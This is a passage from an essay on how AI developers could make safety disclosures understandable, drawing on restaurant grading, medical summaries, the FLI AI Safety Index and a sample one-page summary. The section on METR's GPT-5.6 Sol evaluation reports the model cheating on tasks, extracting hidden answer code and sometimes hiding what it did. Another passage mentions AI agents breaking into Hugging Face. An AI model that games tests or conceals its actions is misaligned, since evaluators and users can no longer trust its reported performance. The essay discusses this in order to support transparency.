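Disclosure rules can change a company's behaviour before the public reacts. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution when they learned they would have to report it. An AI developer might also repair a weak filter before publishing how often it fails. Even a disclosure that few people read can therefore be useful, as long as it has to include a figure that could embarrass the company.

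The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". One of their examples is the 15,000 words an iTunes customer faced before a 99-cent download (Whalen, *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*). In their 2011 article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the failure to the politics of passing disclosure rules, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need a real regulatory response and then find one that would help.

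Their argument is stronger against notices that expect busy consumers to protect themselves than against documents for journalists, legislators' aides and consumer groups, who have more time and can explain the contents to others. Weil and colleagues also see a role for such go-betweens, but warn that they may have their own agendas.

The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest. Weil and colleagues advise against relying on disclosure when nobody agrees how to measure the risk, when nobody can explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency can't oversee the system. Frontier AI has the first problem and, to some extent, the other two. Weil and colleagues would also ban some hazards outright, such as mercury in food, because people's responses to a warning would vary too much. Help with biological weapons looks like a hazard of that kind. A readable summary can't replace a limit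 on models that could provide such help, though it can help the public to judge that limit.

### What restaurant grades achieved

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows became the standard example of a disclosure that works. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county reacted within a month, and from 16 January 1998 its inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card.

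Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. They found three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent.
- Restaurants with an A took in 5 per cent more revenue on average than those with a B. Before the cards, revenue had not responded to hygiene scores at all.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

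Restaurants improved almost as much where displaying the card was still optional, though they may have expected it to become compulsory.

The fall in illness was the most important of these results because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie used the hospital figures to show that kitchens had actually become cleaner.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputed that result. Ho and his colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that, before the cards arrived, southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Illness in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and was already falling. When they applied the original method to other counties in southern California, which had not changed their grading,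 they found almost the same "effect", which disappeared when they corrected the statistical model. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen compared with the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the new rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That could be true, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

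There is therefore good evidence that the grades affected where people spent their money, but only weak evidence that they prevented illness. The grades can also be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and, according to the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

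The disputed figure had already spread widely. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the first study, and officials or commentators cited the reported fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates Ho and colleagues identified.

Where people see a grade matters as well. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent, compared with better ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced that intention by a further 9 per cent, and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. An AI company could put a warning about risks to children on the sign-up screen, where parents will see it, as well as in the system card.

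### Plain-language summaries in medicine

Medicine has better evidence on whether people understand technical results. Under the EU's clinical trials regulation, which took effect in January 2022, trial sponsors must publish a summary for laypeople alongside the technical results. But a summary can meet that requirement and still confuse people.

In 2015 Nancy Santesso and colleagues tested two summaries of the same medical evidence on 143 members of the public in five countries. One was an ordinary plain-language summary from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, and the other was a redesigned version. Only 18 per cent of those who read the ordinary summary understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, and even with the redesigned version the figure was only 53 per cent. The ordinary summary was meant for laypeople, so its writers had presumably thought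 it was clear.

In another experiment, published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch gave people adverts for two heartburn drugs. Some also got a one-page "drug facts box" for each drug, with figures on its benefits and side effects, while the others got the usual small print. Of those who got the boxes, 70 per cent recognised that one drug was much more effective, and 68 per cent chose the better drug when asked which they would take. Among the others, the figures were 8 per cent and 31 per cent.

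AI developers could use the same kind of box to report anything they can count, such as how often a filter fails, but not how often a model causes a catastrophe, because no trial can measure that.

Researchers have done little comparable work on AI. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people as they worked through different versions of a model card, but these were AI experts and analysts who used such models in their jobs. No published study seems to have tested whether members of the public can understand a frontier developer's system card, so a company that calls its card accessible appears to have no published evidence for that claim.

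### What a grade for an AI company hides

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a restaurant grade for AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition, published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew, and could give more weight to the indicators they thought mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7.

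| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F | No |
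| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The other three areas are safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

A parent who relied on the overall grade would rank Meta above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but Meta did worse than both on current harms, which matter more to that decision. Even the current-harms grade mixes safety tests with matters such as military use, so the parent would have to read further.

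One standard rating suits restaurants, but Leslie, who had studied the restaurant cards, thought it would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want low prices and others want the best care (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). People's needs from AI companies vary at least as much.

The letter grades also make small differences look larger. OpenAI dropped from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score is only 0.02 short of a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded all six areas, raising about three of OpenAI's 42 grades by one step would have kept the C+. Some reviewers skipped some areas, so fewer might have been enough. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

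The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Neither indicator measures the safety of a product. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

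Mistral objected that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. The objection is somewhat reasonable for safeguards that only work on a company's own servers, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, since any developer can write one.

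Every grade also needs a date showing how recent its evidence is. The evidence for OpenAI's C+ in risk assessment ends more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the grade does not reflect the attack. In early December, the Future of Life Institute's website still listed the summer edition as its latest.

People sometimes make mistakes when they repeat the results. The institute's own text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its table lists a C. NDTV's article swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Anyone quoting a grade should take it from the institute's table.

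Some of the findings are more useful than the grades. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, and Axios put this in the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A voter can more easily question a company or a candidate about a dropped pledge than about a C grade. The Future of Life Institute's two-page version at least prints the grades for all six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) usefully notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

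Other ratings are narrower, such as SaferAI's, which covers safety frameworks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers disclosure. Some are also out of date. The Future of Life Institute notes that AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025. A reader with one decision to make should use the rating most relevant to it instead of averaging them all.

### Rewriting one test result

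In June METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it tried to measure the model's "50 per cent time horizon". This is the length of software task that the model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

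METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | Plausible range (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
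| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. A company could mislead people without inventing anything, by quoting the last figure to impress customers or the first to reassure regulators.

Here is a version for a general reader:

> METR could not reliably measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, because the model cheated too often. If cheating counts as failure, the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person around 11 hours, though the true figure could be from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figure is over 270 hours, which is more than the test can measure. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated gives 71 hours, but too little evidence remains to trust that figure.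 Based on other evidence, METR thinks the model is not far ahead of the best existing models at this kind of work. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The first sentence gives the main finding, so someone who copies only that sentence will not mislead anyone. Each figure appears in the same sentence as its scoring rule, because a caveat in the next paragraph would soon get lost. The decimal point is gone because 11.3 looks far too precise for a figure that could be 5 or 40. The technical name for the measure is also gone because readers can follow the result without it.

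Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* uses a comparison instead. If you weighed 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, you would doubt the scales. The comparison explains well why METR rejected its own numbers, but it could also suggest that only the test was faulty, when the model's behaviour was a large part of the problem.

Some readers need even less detail. The office manager in the first table could use this: "In tests, this model often cheated instead of doing the work, and it sometimes hid what it had done. Check its results in a way it can't see or change." This leaves out all three figures but keeps the finding that affects the decision.

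### What "low risk" needs beside it

One-word labels can leave out as much as bare numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. The label describes what the model can do, and OpenAI says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the resulting risks. A layperson who sees only the label could easily conclude that the product is very dangerous.

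Readers can just as easily underestimate a risk. OpenAI writes that the model doesn't reach High for AI self-improvement, which a reader may take to mean that the risk is low. But High is the lower of the framework's two danger levels, so a model below it could be harmless or just short of High.

People also disagree about what such words mean. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret phrases from the UN's climate panel, such as "very likely", which the panel defines as a probability of at least 90 per cent. On average, people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the number appeared beside the words.

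A label such as "low" needs five things beside it:

1. **The harm, and who would suffer it.** A low risk of a wrong answer and a low risk of an epidemic call for different decisions.
2. **The period and the number of uses.** Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations. With a billion conversations a week, that is 1,000 cases a week.
3. **Whether it assumes that the safeguards work.** If it does, readers need to know what happens when they fail.
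4. **The rest of the scale.** "Low" means little until readers know whether the next level up is "moderate" or "catastrophic".
5. **Who chose the label, and how sure they are.** A guess by the company's staff and a finding by an outside evaluator should not look the same.

"The risk of biological misuse is low" might then become: "We think it unlikely that this model will help an untrained person make a biological weapon in the next year, provided our filters work. If someone stole the model, they could remove the filters. This is our own staff's judgement, and nobody outside the company has checked it." The new version gives readers the reasons and the main weakness rather than a percentage, because the imaginary company has no honest way to calculate one.

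### A one-page public summary

A company could put all of this on one page. The example below uses the invented model that broke into a simulated network in two of 20 attempts, and adds more invented details.

| Heading | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | What the product can do that the last version couldn't | "This model can complete longer programming tasks. It is also better at hacking." |
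| Worst credible harm | The most serious harm the company's experts consider realistic, and who would suffer it | "A criminal could use it to break into a hospital's network, even if the hospital has never used our products." |
| Test result | The number of attempts, the conditions and the result, including bad news | "With safeguards off, it broke into a practice network in 2 of 20 attempts. With them on, it never got in." |
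| Safeguard | What prevents the harm, and when it would fail | "A filter blocks hacking requests, and we monitor accounts. The filter would not protect anyone from a stolen copy." |
| Who checked | Who they were, who paid them and what they could not see | "Our own staff ran this test. Nobody outside the company has repeated it." |
| What is unknown | The gaps that could change the conclusion | "Twenty attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Real networks may be easier or harder to enter." |
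| Whom to contact | Where to report a problem, and when to expect a reply | "Write to our safety team, which replies within two working days. You can also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services." |

The page also needs a date, the exact name of the model, and a reference from each claim to the part of the system card that supports it. A journalist can then check the claims, and a parent can ignore the references. The company should keep the same headings for every model and leave the old pages online, so that readers can compare the pages.

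Companies will be most tempted to soften their answer under the second heading. A company could write "the model may sometimes make mistakes" without naming a serious harm. Readers can compare the answer with the company's safety framework. If the framework covers biological weapons and the summary mentions only minor mistakes, the company should explain the omission.

Any fixed form becomes easier to game over time. Weil and colleagues found that disclosure systems lose their value unless somebody updates them, and that organisations may neglect whatever they don't have to report. Hospitals that had to publish some safety figures had a reason to turn away high-risk patients. If legislators adopted a template like this, they would need to review it every year or two, and they or a regulator should write the headings rather than the companies.

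A government department or an infrastructure provider could use the same headings with small changes. For a data centre, the test result could be the measured water use of a similar site, and the contact could be the planning officer who receives objections.

### Test the page on readers

The writer of a summary is poorly placed to judge whether it is clear, because the writer already knows what it means. Readability formulas are not much better, because they mostly measure the length of words and sentences. They would rate "The model is High but not Critical" as easy to read, even for someone who doesn't know what "High" and "Critical" mean here.

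EU rules already require drug companies to consult patients about the leaflets that come with medicines. Under the European Commission's guideline, 90 per cent of test participants should be able to find a given piece of information, and 90 per cent of those should be able to show they understand it. In a group of 20, about 16 people should therefore answer each question correctly.

An AI company, a regulator or a newspaper could test a safety summary in much the same way:

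1. Write six to eight questions before the test, based on decisions that readers have to make. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one could be: "What would change the figure of 11 hours?"
2. Find 20 people who resemble the intended readers and don't work in AI. Include some who find reading difficult.
3. Let them keep the page, and ask them to answer in their own words. People can repeat "low risk" without knowing what it means.
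4. Ask what they would do next, and why. A reader who understands every sentence but still doesn't know whether to let a child use the product has not got what they need.
5. Look for false comfort. If the page names an outside evaluator, ask what that evaluator checked. Readers who answer "everything" have misunderstood, and the page should make the limits clearer.
6. Rewrite whatever misled people, then test the new version on 20 different people.
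7. Publish the questions and the results with the summary.

Twenty people are enough to find a sentence that most readers misunderstand, but too few to measure how well the public as a whole would understand the text. To find out whether a new format is better than the old one, researchers would need a larger group and would have to randomly assign each person a version to read, as in the drug experiment.

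Official grades need the same test. Kim and Martin (2021) point out in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that regulators use ratings in many industries, but little is known about what people learn from them. A state that plans to grade AI companies could first show people a sample grade and ask what they think it measures. If most answer "how safe the product is" when the grade covers only the company's paperwork, the state should rename the grade before publishing it.
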